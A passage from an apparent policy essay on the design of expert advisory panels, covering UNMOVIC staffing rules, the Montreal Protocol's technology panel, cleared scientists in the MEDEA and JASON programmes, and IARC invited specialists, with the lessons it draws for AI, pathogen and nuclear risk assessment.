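Blix adopted this approach in his organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April. Most staff would be subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from seeking or receiving instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them. UNSCOM's inspectors had worked under much the same orders, so the more important change was that the UN now chose and paid the staff. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with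 Blix's express approval. Intelligence was to flow one way, from governments to UNMOVIC, through Blix or a single office. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts* (2002), as they had funded UNSCOM in its last years.

A UN contract does not always free someone from a government that expects him back. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen on secondment to the UN, sought asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN refused to extend his contract when it expired. Its staff tribunal upheld the refusal, reasoning that a secondment could not continue on new terms without the Soviet government's consent, and the International Court of Justice let the decision stand in 1987. Blix avoided this problem by hiring inspectors directly, although those who hoped to return to a national laboratory still had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

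Article 100 would not have exposed the hidden antennas either. To find such devices, UNMOVIC needed its own technicians who could take the equipment apart. It also had no sure way to stop an intelligence officer from applying for a job.

The change led to a loss of experience, but it is hard to say how much the new contracts contributed. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, probably in large part because they had no inspections to carry out. Those who remained had to compete for the new posts. Biological weapons specialists were especially hard to replace, because only a few countries had any and each had only a handful. Blix planned training courses and a roster of outside specialists, whom UNMOVIC could call up for particular inspections on UN contracts. The roster was a sensible compromise, since experts could contribute without giving up their careers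 at home.

In less than four months, between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Its teams found some empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group also found none and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier.

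Blix's UNMOVIC inspectors avoided an error that American and British intelligence had made, but they had UNSCOM's archives to help them and never had to uncover a hidden factory like Al Hakam, where experience had counted most. Iraq admitted the inspectors under threat of invasion, so their return is poor evidence that the new rules had won its trust. Still, the rules removed the most obvious grounds for calling the inspectors agents of foreign governments, and the roster limited the loss of expertise, so the change was probably worth making.

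### The bias in leaving insiders out

UNMOVIC still used weapons experts and changed only their terms of employment. Some panels go further and exclude insiders, as the European Commission does with current employees of AI companies. The argument against exclusion is that outsiders have interests too, so it replaces one set of interests with another and leaves the panel knowing less.

Professors need grants and may have spent years defending a position. An AI safety researcher whose donors worry about catastrophe has a reason to think the danger is serious, much as a company scientist has a reason to think it is small. The flu researchers who wanted the bird flu papers published in full also had a stake in the answer, though they did not work for a company.

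A risk estimate can depend heavily on who is on the panel. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, and nobody can yet say which group was closer to the truth.

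UNSCOM faced a similar choice between balanced teams and knowledgeable ones. Buchanan conceded that it had what might be called a bias towards Western, English-speaking teams. He explained that those governments had experts and were willing to lend them, while many others that UNSCOM approached had none or could not spare them. He had an interest in defending the arrangement, but he was right that a more balanced team would have been hard to assemble without losing some expertise.

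The argument is weak because it treats all interests as equally strong. In Barnes and Bero's study, the reviewers without tobacco ties also had careers and reputations to protect, yet 87% of them found that passive smoking was harmful. Leaving out the industry-linked reviewers would have lost little knowledge, because all the reviewers were summarising scientific evidence that others could examine. At Al Hakam, by contrast, a team without weapons experts might have believed that the drying machine was for pesticide.

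Excluding insiders therefore weakens an assessment a lot on the questions where inside access helps most, such as how an unreleased AI model behaves, but little when the evidence is already public.

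## Industry and military experts as members: the ozone treaty's technology panel

The European Commission keeps AI companies' employees off its scientific panel. But the governments behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave people from chemical companies, equipment makers and armed forces seats on their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its committees. Of the more than 900 experts who took part between 1989 and April 2007, 47% came from industry, 23% from governments and 9% from universities, according to the panel's history of its own work (TEAP, 2007).

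The arrangement dates from 1989, when Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), let the technology panel recruit differently from the treaty's science panels. Company engineers were testing replacement chemicals that no journal had yet described, so a panel of academics would have had to wait for the papers. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that did most of the damage to the ozone layer, could not join in 1989 or 1990. The panel invited them only once their companies supported the phase-out.

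### Questions, members and declarations

The treaty's member governments must review its controls at least every four years. One panel advises them on atmospheric science, a second on health and environmental effects, and a third, TEAP, on technology and costs, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*. TEAP's five committees cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. In May 2026 the panel had 21 members, most of them committee co-chairs, and more than 150 unpaid experts served in all, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

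Governments ask these experts narrow questions. In 1990 they asked how soon it was technically feasible to stop using the solvent methyl chloroform, and at what cost. Members may not recommend policies or judge national plans. In 1989 the experts concluded that it was feasible to cut production and use of the five main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Developed countries ended almost all of both by 1996, so for them the estimate was too cautious. Companies that use a chemical might be expected to err in that direction, though the substitutes also improved quickly.

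The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets out the current rules, which governments adopted in 2012 as Decision XXIV/8. Governments nominate the panel's members, and their annual meeting appoints them for up to four years. The committees have more freedom, since their co-chairs can suggest people for governments to nominate and then appoint them in consultation with the panel. The panel also publishes a list of the expertise it lacks. In 2026 it was looking for experts in nuclear power plants, aircraft maintenance, and the recovery of fire-fighting gas from ships broken up in Pakistan. An open call would probably never reach a shipbreaking specialist. The government's official contact for the treaty must still be consulted, so a ministry can make it hard to recruit someone it dislikes.

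Members serve in a personal capacity, and none may currently represent a government to the treaty. Civil servants can still take part. For example, Bella Maranion, one of the panel's three co-chairs, works full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out the treaty in the United States. In her 2025 declaration, published in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, she states that she does not help develop significant American positions for treaty meetings.

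Members must declare their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. As at the US National Academies, strong opinions do not count as conflicts. Past interests that can no longer affect a member's judgement do not count either. A member with a conflict may have to withdraw from the decision alone or from the discussion as well. Even a member who has withdrawn from both may answer colleagues' questions, so a committee can use her knowledge without giving her a say in the result.

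Members may also withhold details of their interests to protect national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all work on related topics. A defence scientist therefore does not have to lie about a classified project, but the rule could exclude her from the subject she knows best.

Daniel Verdonik's declaration of February 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from these forms. Verdonik co-chairs the fire suppression committee and is a vice president and shareholder of Jensen Hughes, a fire-protection consultancy. The US government and an industry coalition called the Halon Alternatives Research Corporation pay for his work on the committee. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members*, he lists "recent past contributors" including BP Exploration Alaska, ConocoPhillips Alaska, the chemical company Chemours,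 and two equipment makers, Firetrace International and Amerex. He describes Chemours as a subsidiary of DuPont, although it separated from DuPont in 2015, so it seems nobody checks the forms line by line.

Other members of the committee have equally direct interests. Yu Bohong manages and part-owns a Shanghai company that makes fire-extinguishing agents, and holds patents on making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases that includes several replacements. Inderpal Singh Kanwal, an Indian defence scientist, runs his country's store of recycled fire-fighting gas. Johan Åqvist advises the Swedish armed forces, whose procurement agency pays for his participation. All of them state that they have withheld nothing.

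Disclosure lets outsiders find out who pays Verdonik, but they cannot see whether he argues for the companies concerned, because no observers may attend the meetings and only members and people they designate can see the drafts. The committees work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views, so a member who thought a colleague was protecting an employer could at least record a disagreement.

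Relying on employers also affects who can serve. In 2007 TEAP valued its members' time and expenses at about $2.6 million a year, most of it covered by employers and sponsors. TEAP reported in 2026 that some companies had since become unwilling to pay for travel or allow time off. The companies that keep paying may be those with the most at stake.

### Fire-fighting gases in tanks, aircraft and ships

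Halons are gases that put out fires without leaving a residue, and people can briefly breathe air containing enough of the most common type to extinguish one. That made halons standard in aircraft, tanks, warships and computer rooms, but they destroy ozone more effectively than CFCs. TEAP's halons committee, which became the fire suppression committee in 2022, included people from the armed forces and industry when it wrote its 2006 assessment. David Liddy of the British Ministry of Defence and John O'Sullivan of British Airways were members (Halons Technical Options Committee, 2007). Its "consulting experts", listed separately, included Steve McCormick of the US Army, Ronald Sheinson of the Naval Research Laboratory, Mark Robin of DuPont and Joseph Senecal of Kidde-Fenwal, which makes fire-protection equipment.

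A university chemist could have tested how well a gas put out a flame, but would probably not have known what the equipment had to do in battle. When a shell pierces an armoured vehicle and turns its fuel to vapour, the system has to release its gas within a few tens of milliseconds, with the crew still inside. A replacement for halon therefore has to be fast, compact and safe to breathe. The committee also knew that some large warships carried several tonnes of halon, and that pilots of certain American-designed aircraft released it into their fuel tanks only before combat. These details affected how much halon armed forces would need and where they could do without it.

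The committee concluded that new military equipment no longer needed halons. The engine compartments of the F-22 fighter used an HFC, and the crew compartment of the Stryker armoured vehicle combined another HFC with dry powder. Many older ships, vehicles and aircraft were too difficult or expensive to convert and might need halons until the middle of the century.

Those older systems could use recycled gas. The committee estimated that the world held about 50,000 tonnes of halon 1301, the type most used in built-in systems, at the end of 2005. Its previous assessment had put the figure at 39,000 tonnes. It judged that stocks were large enough to maintain existing critical equipment. But it warned that more than 35% of the halon 1301 was in Japan, and that national rules made it hard to move gas to where it was needed.

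These estimates mattered because a government could ask the others for permission to make new halon for an "essential use" if recycled stocks could not meet the need. The committee advised against the only two requests, and the governments refused both. Developed countries stopped making halons for fire protection in 1994, and developing countries did so in 2010.

There is some evidence that members did not simply protect their employers. Although an airline employee sat on the committee, it wrote that civil aviation had not adopted alternatives in new aircraft designs and needed to show "focused leadership". By contrast, it called the armed forces' halon use well managed. The armed forces may have deserved this praise, since military organisations held seven workshops on ozone-depleting substances between 1991 and 2009, where they compared alternatives and policies. Even so, readers have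 reason to treat the committee's praise for the military more cautiously than its criticism of airlines, because several of its members were military experts.

Outsiders can check part of the committee's work against measurements of the atmosphere, where halon ends up after it leaks or is used on a fire. The committee's model of halon 1301 emissions still agrees well with those measurements through 2024. The committee also believes that a significant share of the emissions comes from chemical plants that use the gas as a raw material. That explanation would favour the fire-protection industry, so it needs support from people outside the industry.

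The committee could not make airlines and aircraft manufacturers act on its warning. Manufacturers still put halon 1301 in new aircraft. In 2026 the committee estimated that the available stock would run out around 2035, give or take four years, and many aircraft delivered this year will still be flying then.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers use to kill worms, fungi and weeds in soil before planting, and exporters use to treat grain, timber and fruit. Developed countries agreed to give it up by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no feasible alternative. That year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. A separate TEAP committee reviewed each request, the last of which arrived in 2025.

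The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in 2010 that the interests of growers and producers had prolonged the exemptions, whereas in the CFC phase-out large chemical companies had expected to sell the replacements. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the methyl bromide committee for much of its first decade, partly agreed. He wrote in the 2007 history that the committee had become "a target of aggressive business interests intent on dominating the debate" and that governments had supported a restructuring to restore its objectivity. He did not name the businesses. The history's list of experts includes employees of Great Lakes Chemical, a major producer of methyl bromide, and Stemilt Growers, an American fruit company, but does not show which committees they joined.

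It is less clear that members with a stake in the outcome caused the delay. Governments granted the exemptions, and TEAP reported that, with one exception for Russian asthma inhalers, it had never recommended more than a government requested or more than the governments together then granted. Staying within a request is weak evidence, because growers had good reason to ask for plenty. The comparison with the amounts granted is more informative, since it suggests that governments were at least as generous as their advisers. The advisers could still have been too generous, because they relied heavily on information about yields and costs from the governments and growers making the requests.

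Methyl bromide treatments for quarantine, and for some goods just before shipment, are a clearer test of industry members' influence, because governments exempted them in 1992 and the committee has no power to refuse them. These treatments still used about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The committee estimates that feasible alternatives exist for about 35% of these uses, and has suggested that governments limit the exemption for pre-shipment treatment. In May 2026 only two of its 15 listed members gave a company or commercial fumigation as their affiliation, so industry members can hardly be the reason the exemption survives.

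Much of the pressure probably reached the treaty through governments. This also fits a remark in the 2007 history that TEAP had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct on government employees and their paid consultants than on people from industry. The panel was judging itself, and its history is generally flattering. It quotes David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calling the panel's reports "the gold standard". Doniger belonged to the task force that wrote the history, but as an environmental campaigner he had little reason to flatter the chemical industry.

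### Why the outcomes differed

Competition between companies may explain the panel's successes. In 2026 the medical and chemicals committee had members from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Chiesi and Cipla, which all sell inhalers and would probably notice if a rival exaggerated how hard it was to change the propellant gas. But competition helps most when somebody gains from a strict finding. Companies selling halon substitutes, for example, wanted halons phased out. Makers of other fumigants would have gained from a quick end to methyl bromide, but the growers mostly wanted to keep it, even though they competed with one another.

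Companies found it easier to take part because the committees were asked about feasible substitutes, not about who was to blame for the damage. But this cannot explain the difference between the halons and methyl bromide committees, since both had to answer the same kind of question. "Feasible" includes economically feasible, which left room to argue over individual strawberry fields in the methyl bromide committee, while the halons committee mostly judged whole sectors, such as shipping or aviation.

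Governments had also agreed to phase out both CFCs and methyl bromide before most of this work began. The difference was whether the companies had accepted the decision. TEAP had kept CFC makers out until they supported the phase-out, but governments did not repeat that condition for makers of methyl bromide, some of whom opposed the controls. This explanation fits the outcomes well, though it rests on very few cases.

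The chemicals themselves may matter just as much. Halon stays in its cylinder until there is a fire, so an airline that could not buy new gas could buy recycled gas. Methyl bromide escapes soon after use, so growers who lost access to it had to change how they farmed, which gave them a much stronger reason to lobby.

Neither committee needed much secret information. An army could describe its fire extinguishers without describing its armour, and members could usually discuss trade secrets in general terms. In 2026, Canada included confidential information when it submitted a new technology for destroying ozone-depleting gases. The committee recommended the technology for the types of chemical for which it had test data. It declined to assess others that Canada said had been tested, because Canada had supplied no results for them. Readers could see how far the confidential data supported the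 recommendation without seeing the data itself.

### AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons

The table compares these conditions across the two chemicals and the three catastrophic risks.

| Condition | Halons | Methyl bromide | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some members' employers gain from a strict finding | Yes, makers of substitutes | A few, makers of other fumigants | A few, such as testing and security firms | Yes, DNA makers that already screen orders | Rarely |
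| The question is what is feasible | Yes | Yes, one request at a time | For safeguards, but not for the chance of disaster | For screening, but not for the chance of an attack | For reactor fuel or inspections, but not for the chance of war |
| Employers accept the goal | Mostly | Often not | No agreed limit to accept | Weapons are banned, but risky research is disputed | Nuclear-armed states reject a ban |
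| Members can share the evidence | Mostly | Mostly | Only with company permission | Often, except for dangerous methods | Seldom for weapon designs |
| Outsiders can check the answer | Yes, from air samples | Partly, from air samples | For released models | Partly, with test orders | For test explosions, but little else |

For AI, the closest equivalent would be a panel on safeguards. Governments could decide that developers must protect their most capable models from theft, and then ask engineers from several companies how soon the companies could do this and at what cost. The companies compete, so each could challenge a rival's claim that a measure was impossible. But they might all prefer a late deadline, as growers did. The panel would therefore need members from security firms and from companies that already had the protection. If governments asked the same engineers whether the models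 were too dangerous to build, most of the conditions that helped the halons committee would be missing.

DNA synthesis is a better match. Companies that pay to screen orders for dangerous sequences lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, so they have a commercial reason to support a strict rule. Outsiders can test the screening by placing disguised orders, as the MIT researchers did. A panel of screening companies, toxin experts and customers could probably say which checks were practical.

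Research on dangerous viruses is closer to the methyl bromide case. A panel might ask virologists whether a weakened strain could replace a dangerous one in a particular experiment. Virologists are the best people to answer, but they also use the dangerous strains, and one whose career depends on such a strain may sincerely find every substitute inadequate. Scientists who had already switched would be useful members, as would people who could judge the substitute but didn't need either strain for their own work.

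In the nuclear field, the approach suits reactor fuel much better than warheads. Since 1978 engineers have converted dozens of research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which a state or terrorist group could use in a bomb, to fuel that is much harder to misuse. Reactor operators know what their experiments require, fuel makers know what they can produce, and the work reveals little about weapons. A panel on how many warheads a country needs could also recruit insiders, but their governments have not agreed to give up the weapons, and the members could show outsiders very little of their evidence.

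## Giving outside scientists access to classified data

Members of the ozone panel brought their employers' knowledge with them. Governments have also tried giving independent scientists security clearances, letting them study secret material and asking them what would be worth releasing. The scientists keep their university jobs, so they depend less on the institution whose files they read than a warhead designer depends on her laboratory. In exchange for access, they accept lasting limits on what they can say, usually including pre-publication review.

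### Spy satellites and environmental science

In 1960 the United States began photographing the Soviet Union and other closed countries from spy satellites. Civilian scientists wanted the pictures from the start, but when President Carter asked the CIA in 1978 to consider declassifying some, the agency decided the time was not right. Al Gore, then a senator, asked again in 1990. By then the Cold War was ending and the agency was looking for new roles. In October 1992 it set up an Environmental Task Force of outside scientists, which later took the name MEDEA to match an older body of government advisers called JASON.

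*The MEDEA Program* is an insiders' account by D. James Baker, an oceanographer who helped to lead the scientists, and Linda Zall, the CIA officer in charge. About 70 scientists, from most branches of environmental science, received high-level clearances. They learned how the satellites' orbits and sensors worked, which they needed to know to judge the images. According to *Environmental security intelligence* (Barnard, Johnson and Porter, 2021), members studied the classified material in a spy-proof underground facility in Washington.

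Much of the archive was useless to the cleared scientists because the satellites had photographed military targets. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that to judge the pictures' value for his field, "I need to see images collected over the oceans". Foresters and polar scientists had the same problem. The intelligence agencies responded by taking about 1,800 new images of sea ice, glaciers, forests, volcanoes and other subjects that they had never had a reason to photograph. At first, only the cleared scientists could see these. Without the new images, the group would have had to judge the satellites by pictures of military targets, and might well have concluded that the satellites had little to offer.

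The scientists recommended what to release, and the government decided. The oldest pictures were the easiest to release because their cameras were obsolete. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images taken between 1960 and 1972, which extended the civilian satellite record back by 12 years. Glaciologists used them to show that the edges of fast-moving ice streams in West Antarctica had shifted, which many experts had doubted.

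Pictures from newer satellites were harder to release, because a sharp image shows a foreign government how small an object the camera can see. The agencies published only derived versions with a resolution of one metre. An analyst with several reduced-resolution pictures of the same place can sometimes recover the lost detail, so in 1995 MEDEA supported the development of a method designed to prevent anyone from reconstructing the originals. By 1999 the agencies had released thousands of these sanitised images. Commercial satellite companies began selling similarly sharp pictures soon afterwards, but they had none that sharp from earlier years.

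Some declassified images took years to reach the public. At MEDEA's request, the satellites began photographing Arctic sea ice at four sites in the summer of 1999. When a National Academies committee examined the programme ten years later, officials had made several hundred unclassified versions of the images but released none. The committee urged them to publish the whole set, and by 2012 close to 3,000 sea-ice images were public.

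Those images exist partly because nobody told the satellites' operators to stop photographing the ice when the government ended MEDEA in 2001. When the programme restarted in 2008 with 45 scientists, they found that thousands of pictures had accumulated. Senator Dianne Feinstein had helped to revive the programme, which Gore had helped to create. It ended again in 2015.

### The thinning of Arctic ice

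The programme helped make secret measurements of Arctic sea ice available to anyone. Submarines under the ice point sonar upwards to measure how far it extends below the surface. The US Navy needed to know where its submarines could launch missiles through the ice, and it kept the measurements secret. A MEDEA panel reviewed the Navy's holdings, which would have taken a single research ship more than 100 years to collect. Munk, who sat on the panel, wrote to Gore that he had seen "the crown jewels of global oceanography". In 1995 the panel recommended releasing several kinds of data, including the ice measurements.

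The Navy agreed to declassify ice data from one large area between Alaska and the North Pole. The US National Science Foundation (1998) reported that people called this area the "Gore Box". The Navy also rounded the positions and dates in the public files, which made a submarine's exact track hard to work out but hardly affected averages over many years.

Kwok and Rothrock (2009), in *Decline in Arctic sea ice thickness from submarine and ICESat records*, combined the sonar data with measurements from ICESat, a NASA satellite that used a laser to measure the height of the ice. In the release area, the average winter thickness was 3.64 metres in 1980 and 1.89 metres in the last winter of the satellite record, which ended in 2008. The comparison uses two different instruments, but the sonar record alone showed the ice thinning before 2000. The release area covers only about 38% of the Arctic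 Ocean, so these figures are not averages for the whole ocean.

Researchers without clearances can download the sonar data and repeat the analysis, so they do not have to trust MEDEA's members. This is useful because both histories of the programme depend heavily on participants, who had good reason to remember what the agencies released better than what they withheld.

The exchange also included Russia, whose institutes contributed more than 1.4 million winter observations of the Arctic. Together with newly released US Navy data, these more than doubled what was available to American scientists. Russia held 85% of the world's Arctic Ocean observations.

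### JASON and the nuclear test ban

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. Agencies pay its members to study particular questions. Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, reported that JASON had about 50 members, that they did most of their work in a summer session of six or seven weeks, and that about half of their reports were unclassified.

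In 1995 the US government was deciding whether a treaty to ban nuclear tests should allow very small ones. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's warheads, asked JASON whether such tests would help to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Sidney Drell, the Stanford physicist who chaired the study, brought in four people with long careers at the weapons laboratories as full members and authors. Seymour Sack and John Richter had designed the first stages of thermonuclear weapons, and John Kammerdiener the second stages. Robert Peurifoy had been in charge of the non-nuclear parts at Sandia, where he was one of the engineers who pressed for safer bombs. The 14 authors therefore included cleared professors, insiders and some people who were a bit of both, such as Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

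*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) concluded that the existing weapons were safe and reliable and that small tests would add little. Part of the argument does not depend on classified data. The first stage of a modern warhead is a fission bomb containing a gas that undergoes fusion and greatly increases the yield. Supporters of testing argued that explosions of up to about 500 tons of TNT equivalent would show whether the gas had begun to burn, which would give some confidence in the full explosion. Drell and colleagues accepted this, but the main worry was about ageing warheads, whose parts might have to be replaced decades later using different manufacturing processes. Engineers would need to test the rebuilt weapons too, so the tests would have to continue indefinitely, and a treaty that allowed them would limit testing without banning it. Drell and colleagues gave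 higher priority to inspecting the weapons and replacing their ageing parts.

Readers without clearances cannot check other parts. The scientists judged that every weapon type had an adequate "performance margin", the difference between the lowest yield they expected from the first stage and the lowest yield it needed. The four-page public summary gives no figures for any weapon and refers readers to the classified text for a fuller discussion of how to increase the margins.

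The Energy Department had not yet formally cleared the study's summary when a senator quoted a passage, out of context according to Garwin, to support spending on small nuclear tests. The department released the whole summary that day, 4 August, earlier than planned. A week later President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Drell had briefed senior officials and the heads of the weapons laboratories in the preceding weeks, so the study probably influenced the decision, though other advisers were involved.

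The 1995 study did not persuade supporters of testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that an earlier panel under Drell had concluded in 1990 that tests were necessary. That panel had studied how to make warheads safer, which could require new designs, whereas the 1995 study assumed the United States would not develop any. This difference probably explains most of the change, but only someone with a clearance could compare all the evidence behind the two conclusions.

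### Public reports with secret versions

JASON's sponsor received a long classified report, and the public got a summary. The US National Academies have tried to narrow that gap by writing two versions of the same report.

*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), from the Academies' National Research Council, revisited the questions that JASON had studied and also examined whether the United States could detect secret tests by other countries. The committee's nine members included a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, a retired Los Alamos scientist, a retired admiral and Garwin. They read the intelligence agencies' 2010 estimate on the treaty. According to the chair's preface, the classified and public versions have identical findings and recommendations, except in a few cases where the public version paraphrases a classified passage.

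According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the committee concluded that the country could maintain its weapons without testing and could monitor other countries' tests. Seismologists outside government can check much of the conclusion about monitoring with their own instruments, but they can do little to check the one about maintaining weapons.

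Publishing two versions took time. The Academies finished their peer review in March 2011 and sent both versions to the sponsoring agencies for a security check. The public version appeared on 30 March 2012, according to the arms-control specialist Pierce Corden. The committee updated some data while it waited, but parts of the text were a year old on publication. A year's delay would matter little for a report on warheads designed decades ago, but it could make a report on AI models obsolete.

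A more recent study shows how incomplete the access can be. In 2019 Congress ordered an independent review of how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, which the Academies carried out in two phases. The first committee used only public information. The second also received classified briefings and documents, and found that the first committee's conclusions needed no changes. This is some evidence that public sources were enough to describe methods of risk analysis, though not how the government uses those methods.

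Congress ordered the second committee's study, which was meant to examine the assumptions about nuclear risk behind the US national security strategy. But the Pentagon and other agencies controlled the files, and officials did not let the committee see the classified version of that strategy, according to a footnote in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). They also withheld the classified National Defense Strategy, the Nuclear Posture Review and a presidential memorandum on weapons of mass destruction. All of these documents were at the Secret level, which the committee's access covered. The committee had no access to anything above that level, where it thought there might be information critical to its conclusions.

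The National Academies had published a shorter public version in 2023. The 2024 version restored some of the missing text, including additional findings and conclusions, after officials judged it safe to publish. The full report remains unavailable because it contains "Controlled Unclassified Information", which is not secret but which the government still restricts. Three members of the first-phase committee, including Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, could not serve on the second-phase committee and helped as unpaid consultants instead.

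### The sponsor's influence

An agency that pays for a cleared panel usually chooses the panel's question. Greg Mello, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, raised this problem with JASON's 1994 study of the Energy Department's plan for looking after warheads without tests. The department had asked how the plan would contribute to science, skills and confidence in the weapons, but Mello (1995) pointed out in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* that it had not asked which projects were necessary, which mattered most or whether they were worth the money. The study's answer was favourable, as one would expect from those questions.

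Mello also noted that Drell worked at a Stanford laboratory that received about $180 million a year from the department, and that the department selected the classified information JASON saw. He argued that it is hard to be dispassionate when the funding of one's own institution could be at risk, though he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

JASON's study the following year is a partial reply. The department asked a more specific question, and JASON's answer went against people in government and Congress who wanted to continue small tests. But Drell and colleagues also endorsed the department's plan to spend heavily on its laboratories, so the department got much of what it wanted. MEDEA is better evidence that members can change the question, since Munk's complaint led the agencies to collect a new set of images. However, the agencies had no stake in whether a glacier was shrinking, and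 they might have cooperated less if the scientists had been judging the agencies' performance.

Making the question public helps. Mello could criticise the 1994 study because he could read what the department had asked, and readers of the nuclear-risk study can compare its terms with the list of missing documents. A legislature or another body with no stake in the answer could also set the question. This only partly solved the problem for the 2019 review, but Congress could also have required the agencies to hand over the relevant documents.

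Sponsors can also stop commissioning studies. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Pentagon had decided not to renew JASON's contract that year, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, had moved to take it over. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the Pentagon's decision. The nuclear agency kept JASON going with a $5 million contract for three studies, then extended it by up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. This arrangement left JASON dependent for a time on an agency whose work it often reviews. One of the three studies, on how plutonium parts age, was complete but classified.

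An agency can also ignore a subject even while it keeps an advisory panel on it. After MEDEA ended for the second time, Congress ordered the creation of a Climate Security Advisory Council with a similar role within the intelligence community. In 2025 the agencies left climate change out of their annual public assessment of threats for the first time since 2009, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents. The Archive was also still asking for the release of a 2008 intelligence assessment on climate.

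### Conclusions without the evidence

Scientists with security clearances often can't show their data as other scientists do. Thomas McCord, a planetary scientist in MEDEA, used military satellite data to study a meteor that exploded over the Pacific in February 1994. He and other early members had trouble with leading journals because peer reviewers could not see the classified measurements. McCord's paper appeared in a scientific journal in 1995, but the editors' hesitation was reasonable, since reviewers who cannot see the measurements can check only the reasoning based on them.

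The restriction is more serious when a panel gives advice, because its members may be unable to answer an obvious objection in public. The German scientists who reviewed intelligence on the origins of COVID-19 faced this difficulty. Ellsberg's warning also applies, because professors with clearances may stop listening to colleagues without them. JASON's members are perhaps less likely to do this than full-time officials, since they spend most of the year at universities among people who have never seen secret documents and readily contradict them.

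Panels can give readers better reasons to trust them by choosing cleared members who are likely to disagree. Garwin had argued since 1978 that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests, while many people at the weapons laboratories had built their careers on testing. Readers have more reason to believe a statement about secret evidence when both kinds of expert sign it. The National Research Council's nine reviewers were less varied. Five worked for the three weapons laboratories, and at least one of the others had directed one of those laboratories. They were well qualified to find technical mistakes, but a reader worried about a shared outlook would have wanted more outsiders with clearances.

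A committee could also tell readers more about what the public version of its report leaves out. It could number its findings the same way in the classified and public versions and mark each gap with its general subject, unless the subject is also secret. A scientist with security clearance who had not served on the committee could then read both versions and publish an opinion on whether the public one was misleading. Outsiders still could not check the evidence, but they would know where they were relying on the committee's word.

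The better solution is to release the evidence itself, as MEDEA did, but that works only when an agency can separate the useful facts from the secret ones. This was easier with the satellite images, because the secret was the sharpness of the camera and the scientists wanted to know about the ice. It is much harder with warhead designs, because removing the details that would help a bomb-maker also removes those that show whether the weapon works. Test-ban monitoring lies between the two. A government could, for example, publish the seismic record of a suspected explosion without giving the location of every sensor.

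Agencies would probably need to treat each source of intelligence about a suspected bioweapons laboratory differently. An agency might release a degraded photograph of the building's ventilation system, but an informant's description of the same system could identify the informant even after careful editing. Biologists with security clearance could examine both and publish their judgement of whether the equipment suited a vaccine plant.

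For AI, a government could clear researchers to read intercepted messages in which criminals or foreign officers discussed using a model to plan an attack. The researchers could publish how many cases they found, how they counted them and how often the model seemed to have helped, without quoting any message. Their clearances would not let them examine a company's unreleased model, whose test results are trade secrets.

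## Insiders as witnesses, former staff and anonymous respondents

MEDEA and JASON worked because governments were willing to open their files to outside scientists. A panel that lacks that access can still question insiders without giving them a seat or a vote.

### Invited specialists

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes working groups that judge how strong the evidence is that a chemical, job or habit causes cancer. The members draft the text and vote on the classification. Someone with important knowledge and a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist". Specialists join the discussions, but according to IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), they can't chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the final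 evaluation. They can help with other matters, such as how workers are exposed to a chemical.

Companies and campaign groups can send observers, who have a smaller role. According to IARC, observers must declare their interests, may speak only when the chair invites them, and may not draft or revise anything. The ozone panel's members can also answer questions after withdrawing from a decision, but they start as members and step back on particular topics, whereas IARC settles a conflicted expert's status before the meeting begins.

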